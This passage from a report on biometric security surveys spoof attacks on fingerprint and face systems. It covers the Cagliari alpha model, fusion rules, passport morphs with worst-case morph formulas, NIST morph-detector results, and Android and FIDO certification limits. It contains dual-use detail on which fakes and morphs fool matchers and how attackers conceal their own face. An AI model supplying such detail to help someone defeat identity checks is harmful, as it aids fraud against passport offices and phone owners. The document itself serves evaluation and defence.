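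The fitted values for each trait fell into three clusters, which the group labelled low, medium and high impact. They measured impact as the probability that α exceeds 0.5, meaning that a fake's score is closer to the genuine score than to the impostor score in the blend.

| Scenario | Mean of α | Standard deviation of α | Chance that α exceeds 0.5 | Fakes in the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint, low | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.28% | 2009 silicone, alginate |
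| Fingerprint, medium | 0.23 | 0.20 | 12.33% | Gelatin |
| Fingerprint, high | 0.40 | 0.26 | 35.67% | 2011 silicone, latex |
| Face, low | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.01% | Personal photos, 3D masks |
| Face, medium | 0.78 | 0.19 | 89.83% | Printed photos |
| Face, high | 0.91 | 0.11 | 98.75% | Photos taken under login conditions |

The high-impact and low-impact labels apply only within each trait. An average high-impact fingerprint covers 40% of the distance to a genuine score, about the same as an average low-impact face. One set of silicone fingers had a low impact and another a high one, so the name of a material doesn't predict its impact.

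Biggio and colleagues found that α depended mainly on the method used to make the fake, and very little on the sensor, the matcher or the group of users. If that holds generally, a designer can take α from the table, use it to blend a new system's genuine and impostor scores, and estimate how vulnerable the system is to latex fingers without casting any.

To cover attacks that nobody has seen yet, they varied the mean and standard deviation of α across the whole range that the Beta distribution allows. They simulated an attack for each pair of values and plotted the resulting error rates as a band. They checked the bands against two collections of fakes that they had not used to build the model. One contained fingerprints cast in materials such as Ecoflex, Play-Doh and gelatin, and the other contained faces on video screens and on bent photographs, some with the eyes cut out so that the attacker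 could blink.

The error rates for these new fakes almost always fell inside the bands. This was not a very demanding test, because the bands cover nearly everything between a zero-effort attempt and a perfect copy. A designer could not have predicted where in that range the new fakes would fall. The model also cannot represent a fake that typically scores higher than the real person it copies, because α never exceeds 1.

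### Choosing a fusion rule under assumed attack frequencies

Biggio and colleagues also used the model to choose between fusion rules. To give each rule a single figure, they combined the false accept rate (FAR) with the spoof acceptance rate (SAR) for each attack *a*:

$$\text{Combined rate} = \pi_0\, \mathrm{FAR} + \sum_a \pi_a\, \mathrm{SAR}_a$$

Each π is the assumed share of impostor attempts of that kind, and the shares add up to 1. In the case study, half of all impostors made no effort to fake either trait, a quarter presented a fake fingerprint, a quarter presented a fake face, and none presented both. The designer would accept a false reject rate of at most 2%.

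The paper compared ten rules. Two were new and used simulated high-impact fakes during training: a version of the likelihood ratio and a support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between two groups of examples. To make the comparison fair, the paper also gave the extended likelihood ratio the attack frequencies of the case study.

The table shows six of the rules at a 2% false reject rate. The figures after ± are standard deviations over 25 runs.

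| Fusion rule | Real fake fingerprints accepted | Real fake faces accepted | Combined rate, real fakes | Combined rate, simulated high-impact fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 23.2% ± 14.4 | 15.3% ± 14.0 | 9.6% | 17.8% |
| Product | 23.4% ± 15.9 | 4.9% ± 6.9 | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Plain likelihood ratio | 37.8% ± 21.6 | 3.1% ± 4.6 | 10.2% | 23.4% |
| Extended likelihood ratio (perfect copy) | 49.8% ± 28.3 | 4.0% ± 7.4 | 13.7% | 25.8% |
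| Likelihood ratio trained on simulated fakes | 31.9% ± 26.5 | 3.3% ± 7.4 | 8.8% | 19.7% |
| Support vector machine trained on simulated fakes | 17.9% ± 12.2 | 19.1% ± 29.5 | 9.3% | 14.0% |

The rule designed to withstand perfect copies accepted 49.8% of the actual fake fingerprints, compared with 37.8% for the plain likelihood ratio and 23.2% for a sum of the scores.

The minimum rule, which isn't in the table, helps explain how a precaution can backfire. It uses only the lower of the two scores, so an impostor must do well on both traits, as the old belief supposed. But genuine users sometimes get one poor score, so the designer has to lower the threshold to avoid refusing more than 2% of them. At that threshold, the minimum rule accepted 53.5% of the fake fingerprints and even 3.8% of zero-effort attempts. The extended likelihood ratio probably has a milder form of the same problem, because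 it is stricter towards attempts that look like a perfect fake and has to be more lenient elsewhere to keep the false reject rate at 2%.

A designer relying on the simulation would have chosen the support vector machine, which had the lowest combined rate at 14.0%. It had an advantage in the simulation because it was trained on the same kind of simulated fakes. Against the real fakes, the product rule had the lowest rate at 7.1%, and the support vector machine ranked third among the ten rules. The simulated fake faces had an average α of 0.91, compared with 0.33 for the real fakes, so the support vector machine was trained on much better fake faces than the real ones it was tested on.

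The ranking also depends on the assumed frequency of each type of attack. If half of the attempts are still zero-effort and the acceptance rates are those for real fakes, the support vector machine overtakes the product rule once fingerprints make up more than about 72% of the attacks. If every attacker fakes a face, the plain likelihood ratio has the lowest combined rate. The combined rate therefore can't show which rule is best unless the designer knows which trait attackers will prefer, which supports Chingovska and colleagues' objection to averages of this kind.

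The variation between runs casts further doubt on the order of the rules. The support vector machine accepted 19.1% of fake faces on average, with a standard deviation of 29.5 points. The combined rates of the top three rules differ by about two points, while their standard deviations range from 4.8 to 9.4 points. The 25 runs also reused the same people in different pairings, so they provide less evidence than 25 separate groups of people would.

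As in the earlier tests, each virtual user had one person's face and another person's fingerprint. This random pairing is common practice, but it removes any link between a person's two scores. For instance, someone who is careless with the fingerprint sensor may also stand badly in front of the camera.

Wild, Radu and colleagues judged the sum rule more harshly in *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks* (2016), calling it highly sensitive to a single fake. They proposed finding the median of all the scores, discarding any score too far from it, and averaging the rest. Their method also accounts for how lifelike each sample appears. Discarding outliers works best when most samples are real, for example when a system reads several fingers and the attacker has copied only one. With just two scores, both are equally far from the median, so neither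 stands out as suspicious.

### Fakes against deep face matchers

The Cagliari results for faces are now largely outdated because the matchers compared hand-designed features, while most accurate systems today use deep neural networks, which learn features from large collections of photos. In *Deeply Vulnerable*, Mohammadi, Bhattacharjee and Marcel (2017) tested three such networks on several public collections of fakes and found spoof acceptance rates consistently above 90%, and often above 98%.

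Mohammadi and colleagues explain that the networks compensate for the differences between a real face and a fake, and therefore give both similar scores. Their training had not taught them to distinguish a printed photo from ordinary variations, such as changes in lighting or pose. An earlier European research project, TABULA RASA, had found that more accurate face systems tended to be more vulnerable to fakes.

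Later tests with photos and video replays gave similar results. In *Real Masks and Spoof Faces* (2021), the scores of fakes showing a face without a medical mask almost overlapped with genuine scores on three matchers, much as the perfect-copy assumption predicts. *Smartphone Multi-modal Biometric Authentication* (2019) reports that a deep face matcher and a system that combined face and voice scores both accepted every fake.

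*Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks using 100 T-shirts, each printed with a different face. Two face recognition systems accepted about 99% of these attacks when the attacker knew the reference image, as someone holding the victim's identity document might. The attacker also has to hide their own face, because face detection software will otherwise find both faces. When the wearers covered their faces with their hands, such software found the real face in about 8% of recordings on average and the printed one in 99%.

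The perfect-copy assumption is much less accurate for some other fakes. *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (2020) examined attackers who used make-up to resemble their victims. The average score was 0.945 for genuine users, 0.057 for impostors and 0.168 for attackers wearing make-up. The Cagliari formula then gives a mean α of (0.168 − 0.057) ÷ (0.945 − 0.057), or about 0.125. At a false match rate of 1%, the matcher accepted 17% of the attacks, whereas it would have accepted a perfect copy more than 99.9% of the time.

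Silicone masks also fell well short of a perfect copy in one test. In *Custom silicone Face Masks*, Ramachandra, Venkatesh and colleagues (2019) tested masks of eight people on commercial face recognition systems. Ibsen and colleagues report a highest spoof acceptance rate of 28.2% at a false accept rate of 0.1%, and say that a threshold ten times stricter stopped the masks. The optical illusion in Fitzsimmons and Czajka's *Ghost Attack* had a spoof acceptance rate of up to 32.75%.

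An attack's success also depends on the trait being copied. In *Multilingual Audio-Visual Smartphone Dataset And Evaluation* (2021), replayed recordings fooled a face matcher 96.87% of the time but a voice matcher only 25.93%. Fake fingerprints may succeed more or less often against newer matchers than they did against Bozorth3.

These results cast doubt on the idea that α depends almost entirely on the fake. In *A database for face presentation attack using wax figure faces* (2019), two matchers accepted over 92% of the images of wax figures, while a third accepted fewer of them. The matchers used different thresholds, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a designer who used α from the Cagliari table for a deep face matcher could badly underestimate the danger from a photograph.

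A fake with a high match score may still fail against a complete system, because many products also check separately for fakes. Ibsen and colleagues built such a check for their T-shirt attacks. It ignores what the face looks like and measures the distance between the lowest face in the image and the top of the person's body. On their recordings, it separated every T-shirt attack from every real user.

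## Passport photos that match two people

A morph is a face image blended from two people so that it matches both. If a passport office accepts a morph as an applicant's photo, both people can travel on one genuine passport, because later checks use that photo as their reference. This fraud starts well before those checks, whereas a fake finger or a printed photo imitates one person during a check.

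### Who applies and who travels

*Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks* (Marriott, Romdhani and colleagues, 2020) describes how two people commit this fraud. An accomplice applies for a passport in their own name but supplies a photo that morphs their face with someone else's. The other person, who might be wanted by the police, then travels on that passport.

The morph has to pass two checks. When the accomplice applies, an officer must believe that the photo shows the applicant and that nobody has altered it. At the border, an officer or an automatic gate must match the photo with the traveller. The traveller presents their own face, so a detector that looks for masks or printed photos finds nothing wrong. Checks for forged documents don't help either, because the passport is genuine.

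The fraud is possible because many countries let applicants supply their own photos. Nobody knows how often it happens, according to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), a guide for passport and border agencies from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The known cases were found during ordinary border and immigration work. Security World Market mentions a German activist who obtained a passport with an altered photo.

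People are poor at spotting morphs. At a workshop in May 2026, the psychologist David Robertson presented a study in which untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of equal blends of two faces as matches for the fraudster. Explaining morphs to them made only a small difference, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*.

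### The worst case for a known face model

A face model represents each photo as a point, and Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis (2021), in *Worst-Case Morphs*, used the distances between these points to define the best morph that anyone could make of two people. If their photos have the points *z*₁ and *z*₂, and *d* is the model's measure of distance, the worst-case morph is an image at the point

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \; \max\big[\,d(z, z_1),\; d(z, z_2)\,\big]$$

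The formula finds the candidate point *z* that makes the larger of the two distances as small as possible. It uses the larger distance because the fraud fails if either person doesn't match.

Many face models scale every point to lie on a sphere of radius 1 and measure distance as the angle between two points, seen from the centre. Call the angle between the two people θ. Travelling from *z*₁ to *z*₂ by way of some other point *z* can't be shorter than going directly, so

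$$d(z_1, z) + d(z, z_2) \ge \theta$$

If two distances add up to at least θ, the larger one must be at least θ/2. The point halfway along the shortest arc is exactly θ/2 from both people, so no other point can beat it. To find it, the tester adds the two points and rescales the result to length 1:

$$z^* = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\lVert z_1 + z_2 \rVert}$$

The rescaling is necessary because the ordinary average of two points on a sphere lies inside the sphere.

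Suppose a model accepts two photos as the same person if their points are no more than 50° apart, and two people's photos are 90° apart. Neither person would match the other, but the midpoint is 45° from each, so an image there would match both. If the photos were 110° apart, the midpoint would be 55° from each, and no image could match both. The worst case therefore depends on the two people as well as the model. It also depends on the photos, because a border gate takes new ones, whose points lie slightly elsewhere.

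Colbois, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) minimise the sum of the two distances instead of the larger one in *Approximating Optimal Morphing Attacks using Template Inversion*. They measure distance as one minus the cosine of the angle, which gives the same midpoint. If they used the angle itself, the sum would be θ everywhere on the arc between the two people, including at *z*₁, where the image might not match the second person. The definition by Kelly and colleagues gives the midpoint with either measure.

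### What happened with models the attacker did not know

The midpoint is only a list of numbers, but a fraudster needs a photo. Kelly and colleagues therefore trained a network to produce images that a model called MobileFaceNet would place close to the midpoint, but that would look to a human like one of the two people. They made morphs from 506 pairs of similar-looking people who were not in the network's training data. For comparison, they also made morphs with an image generator and landmark morphs, which are made by lining up the features of two faces and blending the pixels.

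They then tested all of these on MobileFaceNet and on two models that had not been used to produce the worst-case images. They set each threshold to keep the false match rate below 0.1%. The table shows the share of morphs that matched both people.

| Face model | Landmark morphs | Image-generator morphs | Theoretical worst case | Approximated worst case | Approximation, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
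| MobileFaceNet (known) | 97.3% | 96.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG16 (unseen) | 63.0% | 65.0% | 100% | 33.6% | 43.1% |
| ArcFace (unseen) | 85.4% | 66.3% | 100% | 47.9% | 61.1% |

The theoretical column shows how often the exact midpoint in each model's own space would match both people. On MobileFaceNet, the images reached that limit. But landmark morphs, made without any knowledge of the model, succeeded 97.3% of the time, so the worst-case assumption raised the measured success rate by less than three percentage points.

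The order reversed on VGG16, where the approximated worst-case morphs matched both people 33.6% of the time, about half as often as landmark morphs. Refining each image individually raised this only to 43.1%. Each model arranges faces differently, so an image at the midpoint for one may be far from the midpoint for another. The 100% in the theoretical column was still correct for VGG16, but nobody had made images that achieved it. Kelly and colleagues called this an open problem.

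The strongest morph therefore depends on which system it is meant to fool and what the attacker knows about that system. A tester who took the attack that scored 100% on MobileFaceNet and used it on VGG16 would wrongly conclude that VGG16 resists two-thirds of worst-case morphs, when ordinary landmark morphs fool it more often.

Later methods transferred better, but their advantage over landmark morphs still reversed on a different model. In *3D Face Morph Generation Using Geometry-Aware Template Inversion* (Otroshi Shahreza, Colbois and Marcel, 2025), images made from ArcFace's midpoints matched both people in 97.5% of cases on ArcFace, compared with 94.0% for landmark morphs. On ElasticFace, which the attacker had not used, they matched both people in 91.8% of cases, compared with 96.0% for landmark morphs. Colbois and colleagues consider full access to the attacked model unrealistic, since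 a real border system would probably be private.

These figures also don't account for inspection by a passport officer. Colbois and colleagues found that their most successful morphs were very blurry outside the face, which an officer might easily notice. A second version looked realistic but matched both people only about 40% to 50% of the time, even on the known model. Marriott and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in earlier work, where a plain average of two photos fooled face matchers more often than a morph did but was much easier to detect. The images that best fool the matcher may therefore not be the most likely to get through the whole passport process.

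### A grid of attempts and systems

A fraudster may not know which face recognition system a border uses, and may cross several borders that use different systems. *Morphing Attack Potential* (Ferrara, Maltoni and colleagues, 2022) proposed a measure of the same name for this situation. The measure is a grid that shows how reliably a set of morphs succeeds and on how many systems. Despite its name, it doesn't rate the effort an attack takes.

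To fill in the grid, a tester compares each morph with several new photos of both people on several systems. Let *n*₁(*r*) be the number of systems on which the morph matches at least *r* photos of the first person, and *n*₂(*r*) the same for the second. The entry in row *r* and column *c* is then

$$\mathrm{MAP}[r, c] = \text{share of morphs with } n_1(r) \ge c \text{ and } n_2(r) \ge c$$

The numbers fall from top to bottom, as the morph has to match more photos, and from left to right, as it has to fool more systems. The most dangerous morphs are those counted in the bottom right corner, because they match the most photos and fool the most systems.

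The formula counts systems separately for each person. A morph that matched only the accomplice on one system and only the traveller on another would count in the first column, although neither system had accepted both. This can't happen in the last column, where every system must match both people.

Ferrara and colleagues applied the grid to 5,748 morphs, with ten photos of each person taken at a simulated border gate and four openly available face models. These are three of the ten rows:

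| Photos matched per person | At least 1 model | At least 2 models | At least 3 models | All 4 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 39.6% | 16.8% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| At least 5 | 23.4% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| All 10 | 7.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These low figures are a poor guide to real borders. Ferrara and colleagues did not test commercial systems, to avoid exposing weaknesses in gates that were in use. Guidelines from Frontex, the European border agency, call for gates that refuse fewer than 5% of genuine travellers at a false match rate of 0.1%. Three of the four models refused between 27% and 32% of genuine attempts, and a model that rejects so many real passport holders will also reject many morphs.

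The grid can show that two attacks rank differently depending on what the attacker needs. In the same test, 51.6% of one method's morphs fooled at least one model, compared with 38.2% of another's. But only 0.9% of the first method's morphs fooled all four models, compared with 1.9% of the second's. A fraudster would therefore prefer the first method against a single weak system, but the second if the morph had to pass every system.

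In August 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 20059, a standard for testing resistance to morphs, which also covers iris and finger images (ISO, 2025). The standard recommends the grid as its measure, according to *Arc2Morph* (Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues, 2026), which used the grid to test a new kind of morph on three leading commercial systems. On photos of real people, with one photo per person, 98.7% of the new morphs fooled all three systems. The figures for seven older methods ranged from 70.2% to 95.9%.

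On a collection of computer-generated faces, the new morphs did worse than the best older method, with 63.6% fooling all three systems compared with 74.0%. When Di Domenico and colleagues switched to ten simulated gate photos of each generated person, the share of new morphs that fooled all three systems at least once rose to 99.9%. They caution that the same image generator produced both the morphs and the gate photos, which probably made them match more easily.

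### Why better face recognition can be easier to fool

Accurate face models tolerate changes in lighting and pose, which helps printed photos fool them and may help morphs too. *Vulnerability Analysis of Face Morphing Attacks from Landmarks and Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) reports that the more accurate face models in its tests were more vulnerable. The difference was especially clear between FaceNet and the less accurate VGG-Face. In one comparison on the same collection of photos, one type of landmark morph matched both people in 83.3% of cases with FaceNet and 59.8% with a third model, ArcFace. *Are GAN-based Morphs Threatening Face Recognition?* (2022) reached the same conclusion about these three models.

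In *TetraLoss*, Ibsen, Gonzalez-Soler and colleagues (2024) call this the "morphing attack paradox". But accuracy doesn't fully determine vulnerability. FaceNet was more vulnerable than ArcFace, even though it rejected 27.5% of genuine attempts in the test by Ferrara and colleagues, compared with 6.0% for ArcFace.

Part of the paradox comes from how testers set the threshold. Suppose an old model gives strangers scores of up to 0.5 and a new one up to 0.3. An operator who wants the same false accept rate can lower the threshold from about 0.5 to about 0.3. A morph that scored 0.45 on the old model and scores 0.4 on the new one now passes, even though the new model is better at telling it apart from the real person.

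Marriott and colleagues measured this effect with face-matching algorithms from 2017 and 2019. At a false accept rate of 1 in 100,000, one type of morph succeeded 1.99% of the time against the older algorithm and 2.96% against the newer one. The newer algorithm refused 0.25% of genuine attempts, compared with 0.73% for the older one. When they raised the newer algorithm's threshold until it also refused 0.73%, morph success fell to 0.07%. An operator can therefore use an improvement in accuracy to refuse fewer genuine attempts or to resist morphs better.

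This result is encouraging, but the attack was weak and the team included employees of IDEMIA, a face recognition company. The success rate of a second type of morph fell from 3.88% to 2.34% with the newer algorithm, even at the original false accept rate, so the paradox doesn't hold for every attack.

At the May 2026 workshop, Mei Ngan of NIST showed that leading commercial developers had greatly reduced their systems' ordinary errors over seven years, but had reduced their vulnerability to morphs little if at all. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that NIST hopes a solution to "the twins problem" would also deal with morphs. A system that could distinguish identical twins might also recognise that a morph is neither of the two people in it. Ibsen and colleagues targeted morphs more directly, training an add-on for existing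 face models to move morphs away from the people they resemble.

### NIST's tests of morph detectors

If the face matcher can't reject morphs, separate software can look for them. A single-image detector examines only the suspect photo, often for traces that morphing software leaves. A differential detector compares the suspect photo with a known genuine one, such as a photo taken at the border gate.

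NIST has tested both kinds since 2018, using photos that developers have not seen. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, describe three tiers of morphs:

- Tier 1 contains low-quality morphs from tools that anyone can easily obtain.
- Tier 2 contains morphs from automated methods based on academic research.
- Tier 3 contains high-quality morphs made with commercial-grade tools.

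The tiers cover both weak and strong attacks, but only those NIST knows about. NIST adds new methods as they appear, and recently added two based on diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator.

NIST reports how many morphs a detector misses when it wrongly flags a fixed share of genuine photos. In 2020, single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when they wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photos. The exception was a University of Bologna detector, which missed only 5% of the morphs in a collection made with software based on the same university's methods.

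In 2025, single-image detectors still did much better on morphs made with software they had seen in training. NIST announced that August that the best of them could catch up to 100% of these morphs at the same false alarm rate, but that the share could fall well below 40% for morphs from unfamiliar software. The best differential detectors were more consistent, catching between 72% and 90% across different types of morph. Ngan and Grother explain that differential detectors usually compare identities instead of searching for the traces of a particular program.

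A passport office can't choose which software a fraudster uses. If it bought a single-image detector because of a score near 100%, it would be relying on fraudsters to use programs whose images the detector was trained on.

### Ten morphs in a million applications

At the 2026 workshop, Ngan cited a leading differential detector that catches about 72% of morphs while raising one false alarm per 100 genuine photos. As a hypothetical example, a passport office might run it on a million applications, ten of which contain morphs. The ten is invented because nobody knows the real number.

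The detector would catch about seven of the ten. It would also flag 1% of the 999,990 genuine photos, or about 10,000. The chance that a flagged photo is really a morph would be

$$\frac{0.72 \times 10}{0.72 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 999{,}990} \approx 0.07\%$$

About one in 1,400 of the flagged photos would be a morph. An officer who spent ten minutes on each flagged photo would need nearly 1,700 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, and might still clear some of the seven morphs by mistake. Half of the flagged photos would be morphs only if about 14,000 of the million applications contained one.

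The example also favors the detector by assuming that the office has a second, trustworthy photo of every applicant. An office that could take such a photo could simply put it in the passport. Without one, the office would have to use a single-image detector, which might catch fewer than four of the ten morphs if they were made with unfamiliar software.

A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the same detector would also miss more morphs. The ranking on NIST's *FATE MORPH* page now uses a rate of three false alarms per 1,000 genuine photos, which would mean about 3,000 false alarms in this example. Ngan and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a detector with no false alarms would be useful even if it missed most morphs, since an office without a detector may catch none.

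Ngan and Grother advise agencies to set the threshold based on their risk and how many cases they can investigate. A passport office might limit false alarms to what its staff can review each day if morphs are probably rare, or accept more false alarms to catch more morphs if fraud is more likely. An airport could skip morph detection for passports from countries that take photos under supervision.

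When software flags a photo, Ngan and Grother suggest several further checks:

- An examiner can look for distortions around the eyes, nostrils and lips, and compare scars, moles and ears with those in other photos.
- The office can compare the photo with the applicant's earlier passport photos. An unusually low match score may point to a morph, although ageing can also lower the score.
- It can search its whole database for the face. A morph may bring up photos of someone other than the applicant.
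- A border officer can check the traveller's fingerprint or iris if the passport contains one.

Combining checks can greatly reduce false alarms. If the office acted only on photos that failed two checks, and the second check had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, about five morphs would remain among 100 false alarms. Real checks probably don't make independent mistakes, because an unusual but genuine photo could fail both.

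### Taking the photo under supervision

An office can avoid most of this sorting by not letting applicants supply the photo. NIST considers prevention the most effective defence. In supervised enrolment, the applicant comes in person and a trusted attendant takes the picture. The accomplice then has no opportunity to submit a morph, whether made with familiar software or by a method nobody has seen.

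In the example above, supervised enrolment could stop all ten morphs without creating 10,000 false alarms, but all one million applicants would have to attend in person, some after a long journey. Ngan and Grother suggest reducing travel by letting certified photographers work in places such as post offices and town halls. The photographers would need training and vetting, and would have to send each photo directly and securely to the passport office.

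Photo booths and secure phone apps are more convenient, but Ngan and Grother trust them less because nobody watches the applicant. Someone could hold a tablet showing a morph up to a booth's camera, so the booth needs its own detector for presentation attacks. A phone app also has to guard against injection attacks.

Supervision takes years to have its full effect, because passports issued earlier stay in use until they expire. Ibsen and colleagues reported in 2024 that only a few countries had adopted live enrolment for identity cards, although a 2019 European Union regulation recommended that they consider it. A border gate must therefore keep checking for morphs even if its own country has stopped accepting photos from applicants. It is better placed to detect them than a passport office, because it photographs every traveller, which provides the second photo that a differential detector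 needs.

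## Pass marks for fakes in phone unlocking tests

Morphs are less of a problem for phones than for passports, because owners enrol their own face or finger on the device. The greater danger is that a thief will unlock a stolen phone with a fake of the owner's face or finger. Test laboratories try several kinds of fake on a phone and measure the spoof acceptance rate for each. A certification scheme then has to pass or fail the phone based on these rates, and a phone that passes on its average rate may fail on its worst one.

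### A separate rate for each kind of fake

The usual reference for these tests is the standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, which covers only attacks at the sensor. It groups fakes into attack species. The fakes in a species share a method and material, such as one recipe for gelatin fingers, but copy different people. Testers must report a separate spoof acceptance rate for each species.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) explains why fakes need different treatment from accidental errors. For an ordinary accuracy test, a laboratory can recruit people who resemble the system's future users, and another such group should produce much the same error rates. Fakes vary too much for results to carry over in this way. The age, thickness and moisture of a fake finger can all affect whether it works, so testers could easily define tens of thousands of types,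 or "species", of fake from current materials, and the results still might not hold for a new material.

A pooled rate also doesn't show which fakes get through. In an example from ISO/IEC, a laboratory tries ten species (types) of fake on two systems. System 1 stops every fake from nine species but none from the tenth, so it stops 90% overall. System 2 stops 85% of the fakes from every species. System 1 has the better pooled rate, but a thief who knows about the tenth species will get past it every time, and past System 2 only 15% of the time. System 1 is the better choice only if something else keeps thieves from using that species.

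For security decisions, ISO/IEC 30107-3 favours the highest rate among the types of fake an attacker could make. The English text in nlfnorm.cz's *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), a listing of the Czech edition, gives two reasons. An attacker would probably choose the fake most likely to work, and might also have fakes that nobody tested. The highest rate overstates the danger from attackers who choose at random or make whatever is easiest.

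A buyer can therefore use the success rate for the worst species to judge how often a thief who knew the phone's weakness would succeed with the laboratory's best fake. That rate isn't an upper limit. ISO/IEC warn that another tester could get a higher or lower rate with the same species, and that a tester's rate could rise with practice.

Buyers may have trouble finding this number because, when a laboratory tests a whole system, the standard requires a rate for each species of fake but makes the worst-species summary optional.

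### Android's three classes

Google sorts the face, fingerprint and other biometric systems on Android phones into three classes. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* sets limits on the spoof acceptance rate, which is the share of attempts with a fake that the system accepts. Level A species are the easier types of fake, such as printed photos, and Level B species are harder ones, such as moulded fingerprints.

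| | Class 3 (formerly Strong) | Class 2 (formerly Weak) | Class 1 (formerly Convenience) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All species | 0–7% | 7–20% | 20–30% |
| Level A species | up to 7% | up to 20% | up to 30% |
| Level B species | up to 20% | up to 30% | up to 40% |
| Any single species | up to 40% | up to 40% | up to 40% |
| Any single species, recommended | up to 7% | up to 20% | up to 30% |

All three classes have the same limits on accidental errors: a false accept rate of 1 in 50,000 and a false reject rate of 10%. The class determines what a user can do with a face or finger besides unlock the screen. Apps can use a Class 3 system to release cryptographic keys, for example to approve a payment. They can ask for a Class 2 check but can't use it to release keys, and they can't use a Class 1 system at all.

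The 7% figure dates from 2018, when Google divided biometrics only into strong and weak. Mohan explained at the time that most fingerprint systems scored about 7%, so it was a reasonable starting point for other traits. Biometric Update's *Android P to require 7 percent FAR standard for authentication* called it a false accept rate (FAR) in its headline, but the limit applied to fakes and mimicry. A false accept rate of 7% would be 3,500 times what Android allows today.

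Google doesn't say whether the limits in the first three rows apply to averages, but they make sense only as averages. If "all species" meant that each species had to stay within 7%, the Class 3 limits of 20% for Level B species and 40% for a single species would have no effect. There would also be no point in separately recommending 7% for each species.

Suppose a laboratory tests six Level A species, each with a rate of 2%, and four Level B species with rates of 2%, 2%, 2% and 40%. The average is

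$$\frac{9 \times 2\% + 40\%}{10} = 5.8\%$$

The Level A average is 2% and the Level B average is 11.5%, so the phone meets every limit for Class 3, even though one of the ten fakes unlocks it 40% of the time.

The average also depends on how many weak fakes the laboratory includes. Without four of the Level A species and one of the harmless Level B species, the average would have been 9.6% and the phone would have been in Class 2. Adding those five fakes, which hardly ever work, moves the phone to Class 3 without making it any safer. For fingerprints, Google reduces this risk by strongly recommending four materials for each type of sensor. If a laboratory tested only those four, a single material that worked 40% of the time would put the average at 10% or more, too high for Class 3.

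Google is stricter about how testers present each fake. For a face system, they move the fake around the phone in steps of 10 degrees to find the position that unlocks the phone most reliably, then measure how often the fake works from there. They can also bend a printed photo at the cheeks, cut out the eyes, change the lighting or smudge the camera lens. Android therefore uses the strongest known presentation of each fake but averages the results across fakes, although a thief can choose the fake as easily as the angle.

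Testers must make fake fingerprints from prints lifted off a surface. Moulds made with the owner's help, like those the Cagliari researchers used, are optional.

### How FIDO tightened its rule

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for logging in without passwords, runs its own certification scheme, which judges each species separately. An early working draft of its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements*, last revised in January 2018, was much more lenient. It called for six Level A species and four Level B species. Five of the Level A species and three of the Level B species had to have rates below 20%, and the remaining species in each level only had to stay below 50%.

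Laboratories made a fake of each species for ten people and used each fake in five transactions, for a total of 50 per species. Each transaction allowed up to five attempts, and the attack succeeded if any of them worked. A system could pass even if one Level A species and one Level B species each succeeded in 24 of 50 transactions, or 48%.

In August 2020 FIDO lowered the limit to 7%. In September 2021 it introduced two levels, with limits of 15% and 7%. It also changed the test from 25 people and six Level B species to 15 people and eight Level B species.

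The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (January 2025) keeps both limits and applies them to every species of fake. A laboratory tests six Level A and eight Level B species, and must tailor four of the Level B species to the technology in the device. It makes one fake of each species for each of 15 people, or 210 in all, and uses each fake in ten transactions. That gives 150 transactions per species and 2,100 in total. For each species, the attacker may succeed in at most 10 of the 150 transactions under the 7% limit and 22 under the 15% limit.

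FIDO and Android can rank two phones in opposite order. In the table, phone X is from the earlier example, and phone Y is equally vulnerable to every fake. Both meet all the other requirements.

| | Phone X | Phone Y |
|---|---|---|
| Spoof acceptance rates | nine species at 2%, one at 40% | every species at 14% |
| Average | 5.8% | 14% |
| Worst species | 40% | 14% |
| Android | Class 3 | Class 2 |
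| FIDO | fails | passes at the 15% level |

FIDO would test more than ten species, but phone X would still fail if the added ones were harmless. Phone X is safer than phone Y against a thief who picks a fake at random, but less safe against one who has read about its weakness. People who break into phones can share which fakes work, so FIDO's ranking seems the better guide for anyone with something valuable to protect.

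FIDO's separate programme for remote identity checks sets both a limit for each type of fake and an overall limit. Each type may succeed in no more than 7% of its transactions, and the attacker may succeed in no more than 4% of all transactions, or 84 of 2,100.

The two schemes also differ in how they treat tries in which the sensor captures no usable image. Android leaves them out of the calculation, while FIDO counts them as failed attacks. If a fake finger produced no usable image in 50 of 100 presentations and unlocked the phone in 5, the rate would be 10% under Android's method and 5% under FIDO's, assuming one try per transaction. A 7% limit under FIDO can therefore be less strict than a 7% limit under Android.

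A buyer usually learns only which FIDO limit the system met. The laboratory's report to the manufacturer and FIDO gives the rate at which the most successful type of fake was accepted, but only the manufacturer may share the report with anyone else.

### What a pass mark means over several tries

A thief doesn't have to stop after one failure. The FIDO Alliance gives the example of a device that allows five transactions and then asks for something else, such as a PIN. The earlier formula for repeated tries also works for fakes. If the tries are independent, it gives these chances of at least one success:

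| Spoof acceptance rate | One try | Three tries | Five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 7% | 7% | 20% | 30% |
| 15% | 15% | 39% | 56% |
| 40% | 40% | 78% | 92% |

A fake that just meets the 7% limit would therefore unlock the phone about three times in ten, and a thief exploiting phone X's weak spot would unlock it more than nine times in ten.

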